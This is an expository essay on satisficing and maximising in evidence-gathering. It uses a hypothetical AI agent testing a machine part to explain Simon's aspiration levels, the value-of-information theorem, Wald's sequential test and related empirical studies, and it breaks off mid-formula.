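# Satisficing and Maximising in AI Decision-Making: How Much Truth to Demand Before Acting

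## What it means to seek enough rather than the most

Satisficing means searching until you find an option you count as good enough, then stopping. Maximising means choosing the option that scores highest on some measure, usually expected utility. Herbert Simon, an economist who also helped to found AI research, coined the word "satisficing" in 1956. The distinction applies to gathering evidence as well as to choosing goods. An agent that is unsure of the facts has to decide how sure to be before it acts, and an AI system can nearly always run another search or test.

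### A machine part of doubtful origin

Suppose an AI agent in a repair workshop must decide whether a machine part is genuine or counterfeit. It starts at even odds and can run tests, each of which is correct 80% of the time, independently of the others. The agent loses 100 units if it installs a counterfeit or throws away a genuine part, and nothing if it decides correctly.

Pettigrew (2024), in *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry*, measures the strength of a belief by a number from 0 to 1, called the agent's credence. Here the agent's credence that the part is genuine starts at 0.5. Utility is a number for how much the agent values an outcome, and here it is 0 for a right decision and −100 for a wrong one. Expected utility is the average of the utilities, weighted by probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* gives the formula as V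 = Σ pᵢ·u(xᵢ), where pᵢ is the probability of outcome xᵢ and u(xᵢ) is its utility. Before any test, the expected utility is 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × (−100) = −50, whichever way the agent decides.

The other two terms concern when to stop searching. *Satisficing* (Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs, 2022) defines an aspiration level as the lowest result the agent will accept. A stopping rule is the condition that ends the search, such as credence in either verdict reaching 95%.

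Each test that favours "genuine" multiplies the odds that the part is genuine by four, because a genuine part gives this result 80% of the time and a counterfeit 20%. A result that favours "counterfeit" divides those odds by four, so two opposite results cancel out. The combined effect of the tests therefore depends only on how many more results favour one verdict than the other.

| Lead | Odds on the favoured verdict | Credence in it | Expected loss from acting on it |
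|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% | 50 units |
| 1 | 4 to 1 | 80% | 20 units |
| 2 | 16 to 1 | 94.1% | 5.9 units |
| 3 | 64 to 1 | 98.5% | 1.5 units |
| 4 | 256 to 1 | 99.6% | 0.4 units |

The credence rises quickly but never reaches 100%, and it rises this quickly only because the tests are independent. Pettigrew gives the example of someone who pulls a locked door, walks off, and comes back to pull it again. The second pull will almost certainly turn out like the first, so it can hardly raise the person's confidence. Similarly, an agent that tested the part ten times with the same faulty gauge would gain little from the repeats.

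### A good enough part and a sure enough verdict

An agent can satisfice on outcomes or on evidence. Suppose a workshop needs a part that will last 5,000 hours and has twenty candidates on the shelf. An agent that satisfices on outcomes takes the first one it finds that will last that long and doesn't examine the rest. An agent that satisfices on evidence sets a threshold for its own credence. If it is testing whether a single part is genuine, it stops once it is, say, 95% sure.

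Artinger and colleagues trace two kinds of search to Simon's 1955 paper on choice. An agent may not know all the alternatives and have to find them one at a time, or it may know the alternatives but not their consequences. Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Motivated Stopping and Motivating Continuation* draws a similar distinction. Outside the laboratory, people have to generate their own options. They also have to gather evidence, which may be costly, and decide when they have enough to choose. The fit with the workshop is imperfect because Simon's aspiration level applies to the value of a result, even when the agent is looking for information about consequences. An agent that satisfices on evidence applies the level to a probability instead.

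How good an outcome an agent seeks is separate from how sure it wants to be of getting it. An agent might search the whole catalogue for the longest-lasting part and be content with 90% confidence in each supplier's figures. Another might accept any part that lasts 5,000 hours, then spend a week checking that the one it chose will. A modest target therefore doesn't limit how much an agent checks. If its score is the probability that it has met the target, it can nearly always expect to learn something from one more test.

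Studies of how people look for information offer some empirical support for satisficing on evidence, since some people in them stopped searching when they believed they had enough for the task. *What is enough?* (Prabha, Connaway and colleagues, 2007) reviews research on library users and other information seekers. In one study, several historians stopped researching when they felt they had enough to write, even where other sources seemed likely to offer more. In another, senior arts administrators stopped when they felt satisfied with what they had or ran out of time, and none of them used a criterion set beforehand.

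That review also shows how easily different ideas of "enough" can be confused. In one place, Prabha and colleagues describe people who satisfice as comparing the benefit of more information with the cost and effort of finding it. In another, they describe satisficing as judging that the information is good enough, without a full cost-benefit analysis. An engineer programming a system to satisfice would need to know which of these procedures to implement.

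### Four rules for ending the tests

At least four rules could govern the agent in the workshop. People probably confuse these rules because they often lead to the same behaviour for the first few tests.

**Accuracy alone.** Under this rule the agent makes its credence as accurate as it can, whatever resources that takes. A common measure of accuracy is the Brier score, which penalises a credence by the square of its distance from the truth (1 if the claim is true, 0 if it is false). Before any test, the agent's expected penalty is 0.25. After one test it is 0.16, and a second test would bring it down, on average, to about 0.12. The gains shrink but do not run out. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011) explains, on any suitable measure, an investigation that might change an agent's credences has a higher expected accuracy than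 no investigation. Pettigrew concludes that unless the agent is certain of the answer, there will always be some further evidence that it expects to improve its credence, though that evidence may be out of reach or take too many resources to gather. Tests that are right 80% of the time never produce certainty, so an agent that cared only about accuracy would keep testing until it ran out of tests.

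**Expected utility with free tests.** Here the agent cares about the truth only because a wrong decision costs 100 units, and testing costs nothing. It will still test a great deal. By the value of information theorem, which Janina Hosiasson proved in 1931, an agent that updates its credences by the rules of probability never expects to do worse by taking free evidence before it chooses, and expects to do better if the evidence might change its choice for good reason. (A test can of course mislead. One genuine part in five fails its first test. The theorem concerns the average over everything the agent thinks might happen.)

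The difference from the accuracy rule appears when the number of tests is limited. Suppose one result has pointed to "genuine" and the workshop has one test left. If that test also points to "genuine", the agent installs the part, as it would have done anyway. If it points the other way, the odds return to even, and installing the part is still as good as rejecting it. The last test therefore has no value for the decision, although it would improve the agent's expected accuracy. An agent that cares only about the decision has no reason to run the test and, since it is free, no reason not to. With two tests left, testing does have value for the decision, because two contrary results would make rejecting the part the better choice.

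**Expected utility when each test reduces utility.** Now suppose each test reduces the agent's utility by one unit. The agent continues only while the loss it expects to avoid is greater than the utility it expects to give up on further tests. Calculating the number of tests belongs to the theory of when a maximiser stops gathering evidence, but a simple bound proves that the agent stops short of certainty. If its credence in the favoured verdict is p, its expected loss from acting at once is 100 × (1 − p). Further evidence, even if conclusive, can't save it more than that. At a lead of four, the expected loss is about 0.4 units, which is less than the one unit another test would take. Maximising expected utility therefore requires the agent to stop there at the latest, with one chance in 257 of being wrong. The agent would stop short of certainty however little utility each test took, so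 long as it took some and the stakes were finite.

The effort of computation also has to be counted. The statistician Leonard Savage, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on bounded rationality, imagined a person who has to risk money on a remote digit of π. Strict expected utility theory would have that person compute the digit, since its value follows from what they already know. Savage thought this would be wasteful if the computation cost more than the prize, and he doubted that anyone could build that cost into the theory without paradox. The agent in the workshop avoids this difficulty only because its tests have a known price and its arithmetic takes very little computation.

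Under the last rule, the agent stops when its credence in either verdict reaches a fixed threshold. If the threshold is 95%, a lead of two is just too small (94.1%) and a lead of three is enough. The agent doesn't compare costs along the way. This is the simplest form of satisficing on evidence, and it resembles the threshold view in the philosophy of belief, which holds that a person believes a claim outright when their credence in it reaches a certain level.

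On one account in the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on epistemic utility, the threshold for belief depends on how much the agent values a true belief (R) and how much it minds a false one (W). Believing is the better choice when the agent's credence exceeds W/(R + W). If R is 2 and W is 3, the threshold is 0.6, so an agent with a credence of 0.65 should believe the claim. If R is 1 and W is 2, the threshold is two-thirds, so an agent with the same evidence and credence should suspend judgement.

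A threshold that suits one set of stakes can be badly wrong for another. If a wrong decision lost one unit instead of 100, knowing the truth would be worth at most half a unit. If each test used one unit, an agent that weighed this loss against the benefit would run no tests, while an agent with a fixed 95% threshold would run at least three. In *A Normative Comparison of Threshold Views Through Computer Simulations*, Huang (2022) tested several versions of the threshold view on decision problems under time pressure and found that their strengths depended on the context. She concludes that a version that worked well across diverse contexts would probably be a flexible mixture of existing ones. This counts against using a single threshold for every decision, though a threshold chosen for one kind of job may suit that job well.

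Of the four, only accuracy at any cost treats truth as something to maximise for its own sake. Under the two expected-utility rules, the agent seeks truth for the sake of the decision, and under the fixed-credence rule it seeks a certain level of confidence and no more. Pettigrew also allows mixed cases, in which an agent decides how much practical gain accuracy is worth and adds the two together. But once accuracy is measured on the same scale as the burden of testing, the agent is again weighing one against the other, and it will stop when the remaining improvement is too small to justify more tests.

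### Sufficient truth

"Sufficient truth" is shorthand for enough evidence for the action at hand. The part is either genuine or counterfeit, but the agent can have more or less evidence about which it is. It is therefore slightly inaccurate to say that an agent that stops at 98.5% has settled for something less than the truth. A claim can still be plainly false even when the agent has sufficient evidence for it.

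The classic argument for letting the action determine how much evidence is enough comes from the philosophy of science. Rudner (1953) pointed out in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* that no scientific hypothesis is ever completely verified, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. "How sure we need to be", he wrote, depends on "how serious a mistake would be". In his quality-control examples, people would demand a high degree of confidence before accepting that a drug does not contain a lethal quantity of a toxic ingredient, but much less before accepting that a batch of machine-stamped belt buckles is sound.

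Rudner considered the objection that a scientist need only report the probability of a hypothesis and can leave acceptance to somebody else. He answered that reporting a probability of p already involves accepting a hypothesis, namely that the probability is p. This is not obviously right, since it seems possible to have a credence without first judging what it is. But the objection does little to help the agent in the workshop, which must install or reject the part whatever probability it reports.

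Pils (2022), in *A Satisficing Theory of Epistemic Justification*, extends the idea to when a belief is justified. On his account, rules for forming beliefs are justified if they reach some threshold of epistemic value, and the threshold varies with the practical context. The workshop does not require a claim this strong, because the agent could hold that the stakes have no bearing on whether a belief is justified and still use them to decide when to stop testing.

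Suppose the part passes three tests in a row, and the agent stops testing at 98.5% confidence, with an expected loss of about 1.5 units. The workshop then reassigns the part to a machine where a wrong decision would mean a loss of 100,000 units. The expected loss is now about 1,540 units, so another test is well worth the one unit it uses. The agent was right to stop testing earlier, but it should now resume, even though it has learned nothing new about the part.

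## Herbert Simon's model of choice by aspiration level

Simon came to satisficing through the study of organisations. His dissertation, published in 1947 as *Administrative Behavior*, dealt mainly with firms, and Artinger and colleagues find the aspiration level already at its core. Economists of the time described decision-makers who know all their options, foresee the results and pick the best. Simon objected that a firm of such people would have hardly any of the internal problems that a theory of organisations tries to explain.

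Simon's *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955) put his alternative into mathematical form. It models "a choosing organism of limited knowledge and ability". Simon mostly had people in mind, but he suggested that definitions of this kind might also guide the design of computers.

### A payoff with two values

The model starts with the set of actions open to the agent, A, though the agent may consider only some of them. It also includes a set of possible outcomes, S, and a payoff V(s) for each outcome s. The model represents the agent's knowledge of the world as a mapping from each action a to a subset of S, written Sₐ, which contains every outcome that might follow from that action. The less the agent knows about an action, the larger this subset is.

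So far this is ordinary decision theory. A maximiser could choose the action with the highest expected payoff or, if it had no probabilities, the action whose worst outcome is least bad. Either way, it would have to put a value on every outcome and rank them. Simon saw "a complete lack of evidence" that people can perform these computations when choices are at all complex.

Simon's main simplification was to let the payoff function V take only two values, 1 for satisfactory and 0 for unsatisfactory. Someone selling a house might count any price of $15,000 or more as satisfactory. The agent first picks out a set of satisfactory outcomes, S′, and then looks for an action whose possible outcomes all lie inside S′. Such an action guarantees a satisfactory result.

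An obvious objection is that a seller would rather have $25,000 than $16,000, even if both are satisfactory. Simon had two main answers. First, the seller may never face that choice, because offers often arrive one at a time and each needs a reply before the next one comes. Second, a payoff with only two values may fairly approximate the seller's preferences if extra money matters less and less to the seller above a certain price. The second answer is weaker because it depends on that condition.

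Aspiration levels also work for goods that are hard to compare. A person choosing between two jobs may care about salary, climate and prestige without knowing how much salary a better climate is worth. Simon gave each of these its own aspiration level and counted a job as satisfactory if it reached all of them. The person can therefore judge a job without working out how much pay to trade for climate, which a maximiser would have to do.

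### Gathering only the information that bears on success

An agent often knows what it wants but not which actions will bring it about. In the extreme case, as far as it knows, any action could lead to any outcome. It then has to gather information, and Simon described how a payoff with two values reduces how much it needs.

The agent begins with a very coarse mapping from actions to outcomes. It picks out some satisfactory outcomes and gathers information to refine only the part of the mapping that involves them. It then looks for an action that leads only to satisfactory outcomes. For example, an agent that needs a machine part to last 5,000 hours would study whether a candidate might fail before then, but not whether it would last 8,000 hours or 9,000. It would drop a candidate as soon as it learned that the part could not last long enough.

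Once the agent finds a suitable action, more information can't improve its choice, because the payoff is already 1, the highest possible. Simon added in a footnote that the agent doesn't have to estimate what further information would cost, which a maximiser would need to know before deciding to stop.

This result depends on the agent being able to rule out every unsatisfactory outcome. In the workshop with the doubtful part, the tests never give certainty, so no action would qualify under Simon's rule and the agent would have no reason to stop testing. It would also need a credence threshold. The statistician Abraham Wald's sequential test, for example, stops when the evidence reaches a preset strength.

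Simon thought that chess players use something like this procedure in the middle and end game. A player choosing White's twentieth move, for example, thinks of some clearly won positions, finds a move that seems to lead to one of them, and then examines Black's replies. If a reply leads to a different position that also turns out to be winning, the player adds that position to the satisfactory set. If a reply lets Black escape, the player may reject the move and try another.

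To estimate how much work this saves, Simon tried it on two middle-game positions. A sequence of sixteen moves, eight by each side, allows about 10²⁴ legal variations, but he needed to examine fewer than 100 lines of play in each position. This was a rough estimate from a very small trial. Simon recognised that the saving depends on clearly won positions making up a good share of the positions that are in fact won, and on the player noticing when a position changes category. A beginner using the same threshold would save much less, or would stop at moves that don't win.

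He drew a second comparison with linear programming, a method of planning under limits that take the form of linear inequalities. A wartime mobilisation plan, for instance, must not use more workers or steel than the economy has. Planners distinguish between finding a feasible plan, which respects all the limits, and finding the optimal one. Simon proposed adding the aspiration level as one more inequality, so that a plan counts as feasible only if its payoff exceeds a given amount. The planner can then stop at the first feasible plan without asking whether a better one exists. (A planner could also approach the optimum this way, by raising the required payoff until no plan met it. The saving comes from not doing so.)

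### A level that rises and falls

In the model so far, there may be several satisfactory actions or none. If there are several, Simon's agent takes the first it finds, but if there are none, it needs some way to avoid searching forever.

In Simon's model, the aspiration level rises when satisfactory options are easy to find and falls when they are hard to find. A seller who gets three good offers in a morning will start to ask for more, while one who gets none for a month will settle for less. Over time, these adjustments tend to leave the agent with at least one satisfactory option, but not many.

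The agent could also respond to failure by looking for new actions instead of lowering its standards. Simon called agents more persistent the more they relied on this search. He had noticed the tendency when he gave students and friends a problem about a risky business decision. They were extremely reluctant to choose among the alternatives it allowed and tried to invent safer ones.

An agent could calculate the best degree of persistence if it knew what resources it would need to find new options and could measure them on the same scale as the payoff. Simon replied that agents generally don't know what resources they would need. His reply also bears on the objection that satisficing is really a form of optimising.

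Simon admitted that his rule for adjusting the aspiration level was vague, and he did not say how fast the level should move. Van Baal (2026), in *The Consumer's Reservation Price as an Adaptive Aspiration Level*, measured how fast it moves in an online experiment with 428 people. Participants made simulated shopping trips and paid a fee in experimental money for each seller they visited. Before the first visit and after each price they turned down, they stated the most they would pay, under a procedure that rewards honest answers.

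A buyer who raises this maximum is lowering their aspiration, because paying more is a worse deal. When the lowest price people had seen was above their maximum, they raised the maximum by about 35 cents for each euro of the gap. When it was below, they cut the maximum by about 78 cents per euro. Aspirations moved in the direction Simon expected and apparently rose faster than they fell, though the difference in speed was only weakly significant once van Baal accounted for the correlation between each person's answers.

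An adaptive aspiration level didn't make searching worthwhile, either. Participants finished with an average of 594.58 experimental euros. They could have kept 600 by visiting no sellers, though they had no way of knowing this in advance.

### Selling a house

In an appendix, Simon showed how a seller with enough information could calculate the best aspiration level. Each day the seller sets an acceptance price. If the day's highest offer exceeds that price, the seller takes the offer. Otherwise, the seller keeps the house and sets a new price the next day.

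Let Wᵢ be the sale price the seller can expect at the start of day i, given the best possible acceptance prices from then on. An offer on day i is worth taking only if it beats what the seller can expect by waiting, which is Wᵢ₊₁. The best acceptance price is therefore dᵢ = Wᵢ₊₁. If y is the day's highest offer, the expected price at the start of the day is

Wᵢ = P(y ≥ dᵢ) × E(y | y ≥ dᵢ) + P(y < dᵢ) × Wᵢ₊₁.

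The first term covers the case where the seller accepts, and the second covers the case where the seller waits. Simon obtained the same condition by writing the expected sale price over all days and differentiating it with respect to each day's acceptance price. If there is a last day on which the seller will accept any offer, the seller can work backwards from that day.

Suppose the seller has three days, and each day's highest offer is equally likely to fall anywhere between $10,000 and $20,000. On the third day the seller takes any offer and can expect $15,000, so that is the acceptance price for the second day. At the start of the second day, the seller has an even chance of getting an acceptable offer, which would average $17,500, and an even chance of having to wait for an expected $15,000. The average of the two, $16,250, is the acceptance price for the first day. The procedure brings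 in about $16,950 on average.

An acceptance price is easy to use, since the seller only has to compare it with an offer. But setting the best one requires what Simon called "virtually complete information" about the probabilities of offers on all the later days. If the seller gets these probabilities wrong, the calculation can lead to a lower sale price. Suppose offers actually range from $8,000 to $16,000, but the seller uses the acceptance prices above. The seller will refuse every offer on the first day and seven out of eight on the second, and will receive about $12,440 on average, compared with about $13,560 if the same method had used the right probabilities.

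Simon thought that real sellers use a simpler method, in which they start with a high acceptance price, watch the offers, and raise or lower the price until they accept one, "without ever making probability calculations".

### The paper that supplied the name

The 1955 paper never uses the word "satisficing". Simon introduced it in a 1956 sequel about the environments in which agents choose, "Rational Choice and the Structure of the Environment", published in *Psychological Review*. In his autobiography, *Models of My Life*, he said the article presented a formal model, built around the metaphor of a maze, of how an organism could meet many needs at a satisfactory level and survive.

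Miłkowski (2016), in *Models of Environment*, counts the structure of the environment among the most important factors in Simon's theory. A creature with very limited powers of thought can do well with a simple rule, provided the rule suits its surroundings, so judging an aspiration level requires looking at the environment as well as the agent.

Economists were slow to take up Simon's model. Artinger and colleagues found only 35 citations of his 1955 paper up to 1969. Interest grew in the 1970s, and Simon won the Nobel Memorial Prize in Economic Sciences in 1978.

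### Known risks and deep uncertainty

By then the idea had begun to divide into two research traditions, which Artinger and colleagues trace to different parts of the same paper. One, from the appendix on the house sale, deals with risk, where the agent knows what could happen and how probable it is. The other, from the main text, deals with uncertainty in a strong sense, where the agent can't list everything that could happen, and with problems such as chess that have clear rules but too many possibilities to work through.

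Under risk, researchers start from expected utility and ask how an aspiration level changes it. Some models leave out search. For example, an agent whose payoff is 1 if it reaches the level and 0 otherwise maximises its expected payoff by choosing the option most likely to reach the level. Other models include search, and in these the best policy is often to use an aspiration level. In the "secretary problem", an employer who wants the best candidate sees them in random order and must accept or reject each on the spot. The optimal policy is to see about 37% of them without hiring anyone, then take the first who is better than all of those.

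Under deep uncertainty, no one can calculate an optimal policy to use as the standard, so researchers observe the rules that people, often experts, use and test them against more complex methods on cases new to both. In his later Nobel lecture, which Artinger and colleagues quote, Simon said that decision-makers can satisfice by finding either an optimal solution for a simplified world or a satisfactory one for a more realistic world, and that neither approach is better in general.

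### How people stop in the laboratory

It is hard to tell from someone's final choice whether they satisficed. A person who takes the third of ten options may have stopped there, or may have examined all ten and liked the third best. In *Search and Satisficing*, Caplin, Dean and Martin (2011) found a way to observe the search as it happened.

The participants, undergraduates at New York University, chose among 10, 20 or 40 sums of money. Each sum was expressed as three or seven additions and subtractions written out in words, so working out its value took some effort. In an ordinary version of the task with no time limit, the students missed the best option almost 38% of the time and gave up an average of $3.12 a round.

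In the main version, 76 students could change their selection at any point during two minutes. The computer paid them for whatever they had selected at a random moment, which they learned only afterwards. This gave them a reason to keep the best option found so far selected throughout, and their changes of selection recorded the course of the search.

Two patterns fitted Simon's model. The students nearly always switched to a more valuable option, as they would if they examined options one by one and understood each before moving on. They also tended to keep searching while their current option was below a certain value and to stop once it was above. Caplin and colleagues estimated this value for each version of the task, using data from the 68 students whose switches best fitted a one-by-one search.

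| Options | Operations in each sum | Estimated stopping level | Rounds in which students missed the best option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | $9.54 | 11% |
| 20 | 3 | $11.18 | 26% |
| 40 | 3 | $15.54 | 38% |
| 10 | 7 | $6.36 | 47% |
| 20 | 7 | $9.95 | 59% |
| 40 | 7 | $10.84 | 81% |

These levels correctly described about 86% of decisions to stop or continue when the sums were simple and 78% when they were complicated. Stopping at random would have matched 50%. A few students hardly followed the rule at all.

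Caplin and colleagues tested two other explanations. If students had searched for a fixed time, those who found a valuable option at once would have kept looking, but they stopped early. If students had looked at every option and made arithmetic mistakes, they would have switched to worse options far more often than they did.

The students were not optimising in the way that the theory of search under known risks prescribes. They had seen a graph of the distribution of values, so the best stopping level depended only on the effort of examining one more option, not on the number of options. Yet they set higher levels for larger sets. In the ordinary version with simple sums, the estimated level was $10.05 for ten options and $16.38 for forty. For someone who values every dollar equally, the first level makes sense if examining another option takes effort worth about 32 cents, and the second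 only if it takes about 7 cents, but the sums were no easier in the larger sets.

In the main version, the chance that further search would affect the payment fell as time passed, so an optimiser would have lowered the aspiration level during each round. Caplin and colleagues found little sign of this. They suggest that students may have applied a rule of thumb from everyday life, where a larger selection is a reason to search longer because people don't yet know what is on offer.

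Other evidence is more mixed. In *Search Dynamics in Consumer Choice under Time Pressure*, Reutskaja, Nagel and colleagues (2011) tracked people's eyes as they chose between items with a time limit. Participants were good at picking the best item they had seen, and they stopped searching according to a rule that combined features of satisficing and optimal search.

### How dealers price used cars

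The best evidence that people satisfice when real money is at stake and nobody knows the probabilities probably comes from the German used-car market. In *How heuristic pricing shapes the aggregate market*, Artinger and Gigerenzer (2025) used online advertisements to track the prices of 16,356 cars, covering two BMW models and 628 dealers, over 15 months from December 2010. They separately interviewed 55 dealers.

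A car dealer is in a similar position to Simon's house seller. Most dealers first priced a car well above the cheapest matching one on the market, waited, and then cut the price. Among dealers who changed their prices, the average wait was 33 days and the average cut was 3.4%. About 97% of price changes were reductions. This is evidence against dealers having followed the strategy in standard economic models of such markets, in which sellers vary their prices at random and so raise them about as often as they lower them.

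Artinger and Gigerenzer describe a "cheap twin paradox", in which a dealer may offer two practically identical cars at different prices because one has been on the lot longer and has already had its price cut. For 14% of the cars, the same dealer was offering a practically identical car at a different price on the same day. A dealer who calculated the best price for each car would have little reason to do this.

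The study found that 97% of the dealers used an aspiration level, but that figure includes 117 dealers, or 19%, who set one price and never changed it. They had an aspiration level in that they waited for a buyer who would meet it, but they did not adjust it as Simon described. They accounted for only 3% of the cars.

Dealers also seemed to adapt their rule to local conditions. Each additional competitor in the region was associated with a waiting period about 3% shorter, perhaps because a dealer in a busy market learns sooner that a price is too high. But the number of competitors, population density and local income together explained only about 3% of the variation in waiting times. Artinger and Gigerenzer report only what they call "first evidence" that dealers can earn more with their rule than with the strategy in the economic model. This evidence doesn't rule out that another strategy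 would have earned even more.

### When a simple rule wins

Simple rules save effort, and some also give more accurate answers, which is a second reason to use them. Take-the-best is a rule for judging which of two things scores higher on some measure, such as which of two houses is worth more. It uses only the most reliable clue on which they differ. Artinger and colleagues report a comparison on 20 data sets between take-the-best and multiple regression, which weighs all the clues together. Take-the-best was more accurate on new cases, though regression was more accurate on the cases used to fit it.

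Two kinds of error explain this. Bias is the error a method makes because its form doesn't match the world. Variance is the error that comes from estimating the method's settings from a limited sample, since another sample would have given different settings. A prediction's expected squared error is the squared bias, plus the variance, plus noise that no method can remove. A complex method usually has less bias but more variance, because it has more settings to estimate. When data are scarce, the added variance can outweigh the reduction in bias.

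In some environments a simple rule has no more bias than a complex one. If each clue matters more than all the lesser clues combined, looking only at the most important clue on which the options differ gives the same answer as weighing them all. This may help explain the success of a rule marketing managers use, which predicts that customers will buy again if they have bought something within a set number of days. Artinger and colleagues cite a study of 60 datasets in which this rule predicted future events better than any rival, including machine learning methods with access to more information.

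Investors can divide money equally among N assets without estimating anything. The standard optimising model requires estimates of how each asset behaves and how the assets move together. To do better than equal division, it would need about 250 years of stock data for 25 assets and about 500 years for 50. Harry Markowitz, who devised the model, divided his own retirement savings equally. However, equal division involves no aspiration level and no search, as Artinger and colleagues acknowledge, so its success is evidence for simplicity rather than for satisficing in particular. Most of the other comparisons measured how well a rule predicts from data, not whether it ends a search at the right time.

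Simple rules lose their advantage when data are plentiful. In a study of 63 data sets, they did well with small samples, but the advantage disappeared as the samples grew. They also lose their advantage when the agent knows the probabilities, because the agent then has nothing to estimate and a simple rule only adds bias.

How much a satisficer loses depends on the aspiration level. Suppose the house seller knows that offers are equally likely to fall anywhere between $10,000 and $20,000, but uses a fixed acceptance price of $15,000 on the first two days instead of calculating the best one for each. The seller will get about $78 less on average than the optimum of roughly $16,950. With a fixed price of $19,000, the average loss is about $1,100.

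## When a maximiser stops gathering evidence

A satisficer stops gathering evidence at a preset level, whereas a maximiser stops when the expected benefit of more evidence no longer outweighs the utility lost in gathering it. To find that point, the maximiser needs the value of information, which is how much it can expect its utility to rise if it learns something before choosing, not counting any utility lost in learning it.

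### Why free evidence never lowers expected utility

*Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) recounts a puzzle from the philosopher A. J. Ayer about betting on a horse called Eclipse. One estimate of the horse's chances uses only the fact that the champion jockey will ride it, while another uses many more facts. On the theory of probability that Ayer was criticising, each estimate is correct relative to its own evidence, so why should anyone prefer to bet on the second? In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good replied with the best-known proof that an agent who uses more evidence can expect to choose at least as well, and often better.

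His argument is easiest to follow in the example of the workshop with the doubtful part. Suppose the agent starts at even odds and can run only one free test, which is right 80% of the time. The table splits the expected utility of each choice by possible test result.

| | Test favours "genuine" | Test favours "counterfeit" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Install the part | −10 | −40 | −50 |
| Reject the part | −40 | −10 | −50 |
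| Take the better choice after each result | −10 | −10 | −20 |

The first −10, for example, is the 10% chance that the part is counterfeit but passes the test (0.5 × 0.2), multiplied by the loss of 100. An agent that decides now must pick one row and accept both of its figures, while an agent that tests first can pick the better figure in each column. The agent that tests could still pick the same row in both columns, so its expected result can't be worse. Here the test is worth 30 units.

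The general proof has the same form. Suppose there are hypotheses Hᵢ, actions aⱼ and possible results Eₖ, and let uᵢⱼ be the utility of action aⱼ if Hᵢ is true. The figure in row j and column k is

g(j, k) = Σᵢ P(Hᵢ) × P(Eₖ | Hᵢ) × uᵢⱼ,

where P(Eₖ | Hᵢ) is the probability of result Eₖ if Hᵢ is true.

1. The figures in row j add up to the ordinary expected utility of action aⱼ. Choosing now is therefore worth the largest row total, maxⱼ Σₖ g(j, k).
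2. If the agent sees result Eₖ and updates by Bayes' rule, its new expected utilities are the figures in column k divided by P(Eₖ). The division doesn't change which figure is largest, so the agent picks the largest in the column. Choosing after the test is worth Σₖ maxⱼ g(j, k).
3. Let j* be the row with the largest total. In every column, the largest figure is at least as large as g(j*, k). Adding up the columns gives Σₖ maxⱼ g(j, k) ≥ Σₖ g(j*, k), and the right-hand side is the value of choosing now.

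The two sides are equal only if row j* has the largest figure in every column, ties included. Evidence therefore has positive value only if at least one possible result would make another choice better than the agent's present one.

The theorem is less obvious than it can seem, because true evidence can lead an agent to a worse choice. Pettigrew imagines someone who thinks that sun, wind and rain are equally likely. Staying in is worth 8 units. Going out is worth 14 in sun, 6 in wind and 1 in rain, an average of 7, so the person stays in. If they learn that it isn't raining, the average for going out rises to 10 and they go. On a windy day, this leaves them two units worse off. On a sunny day it leaves them six units better off, and on a rainy day finding out makes no difference. Finding out whether it is raining therefore gains them 1.33 units on average.

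Hosiasson's 1931 version concerned a long series of bets. Torsell illustrates it with coins from a bag, where each colour has its own known bias. A bettor who learns the colour before each toss can suit the bet to the coin or ignore the colour and bet as before.

Frank Ramsey had found a proof in the 1920s, but it appeared only sixty years after his death, as *Weight or the Value of Knowledge* (1990). He considered the best expected utility open to an agent at each credence. A graph of this utility sags in the middle, where the agent is unsure. Evidence moves the agent to one of several new credences whose average is the old one. A straight line between two points on the curve runs above it, and the gap at the old credence is the value of the evidence.

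In the workshop, the curve has two straight sides that meet at −50, where the credence is 0.5. The first test moves the agent to 0.8 or 0.2, which are on opposite sides, and gains 30 units. From 0.8, a second test would move the agent to 0.94 or back to 0.5. Both points lie on the same straight side, so the second test alone is worth nothing. Skyrms explains in *The Value of Knowledge* that Ramsey assumed an agent able to adjust its action by small degrees. For such an agent, the curve bends everywhere and all relevant evidence has some value, whereas an agent with only two options may find a relevant test useless.

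### Free tests without a limit

A test that has no value on its own can still have value as part of a series. With enough tests, some run of results could overturn any lead one option has over the others, so further evidence could always change the choice of a maximiser with unlimited free tests.

The maximiser also has no best place to stop, because waiting for a larger lead for one verdict always reduces the expected loss but never to zero. If it stops when one verdict leads by three, the expected loss is about 1.5 units. If it waits for a lead of seven, the loss is about 0.006.

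Skyrms described the result as a paradox. If free information is always available and the agent can always postpone its decision, an agent that always takes the information "would never act". He argued that this policy misapplies Good's theorem, which compares choosing now with learning something and then choosing. An agent that keeps learning forever never makes the later choice. It has to evaluate its whole policy, including the loss from never deciding.

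A deadline is one reason a maximiser might stop gathering evidence. Suppose the workshop allows eleven free tests and the first six all favour "genuine". The other five can't reverse the verdict, so the agent has no reason to run them.

### Wald's test and the price of an observation

A penalty for each test also gives the agent a reason to stop testing. The mathematics dates from the Second World War. QuantEcon's open economics lecture *A Bayesian Formulation of Friedman and Wald's Problem* traces it to a question that reached Milton Friedman and W. Allen Wallis at the US government's Statistical Research Group. Abraham Wald solved the problem by letting the observations already made determine how many more to take.

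Wald's sequential probability ratio test uses the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the results so far if one hypothesis is true, divided by their probability if the other is true. Sampling continues while the ratio stays between two fixed limits. Once it reaches a limit, the tester accepts the hypothesis it favours. In the workshop, each result multiplies or divides the ratio by four, so with limits of 64 and 1/64, sampling stops when either verdict leads by three.

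An agent that fixed the number of tests in advance and went with the majority would need eleven to bring its chance of error below 1.6%. Stopping at a lead of three achieves this with fewer than five tests on average, though an unlucky run can take longer. Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that no other procedure with error rates as low or lower needs fewer tests on average, whichever hypothesis is true.

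A maximiser has to derive Wald's limits from the losses from errors and from testing, whereas a tester can choose them to give whatever error rates seem acceptable. In *Bayes and Minimax Solutions of Sequential Decision Problems*, Arrow, Blackwell and Girshick (1949) worked out the best policy for an agent that can, at every stage, either stop and act or make another observation. They gave explicit solutions for cases like the workshop, with two actions and a fixed loss for each observation.

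Their method was to reason backwards from later decisions to earlier ones. Let J(p) be the smallest total loss the agent can expect from now on if its credence that the part is genuine is p. With a price of c per test,

J(p) = min{100 × (1 − p), 100 × p, c + E[J(p′)]}.

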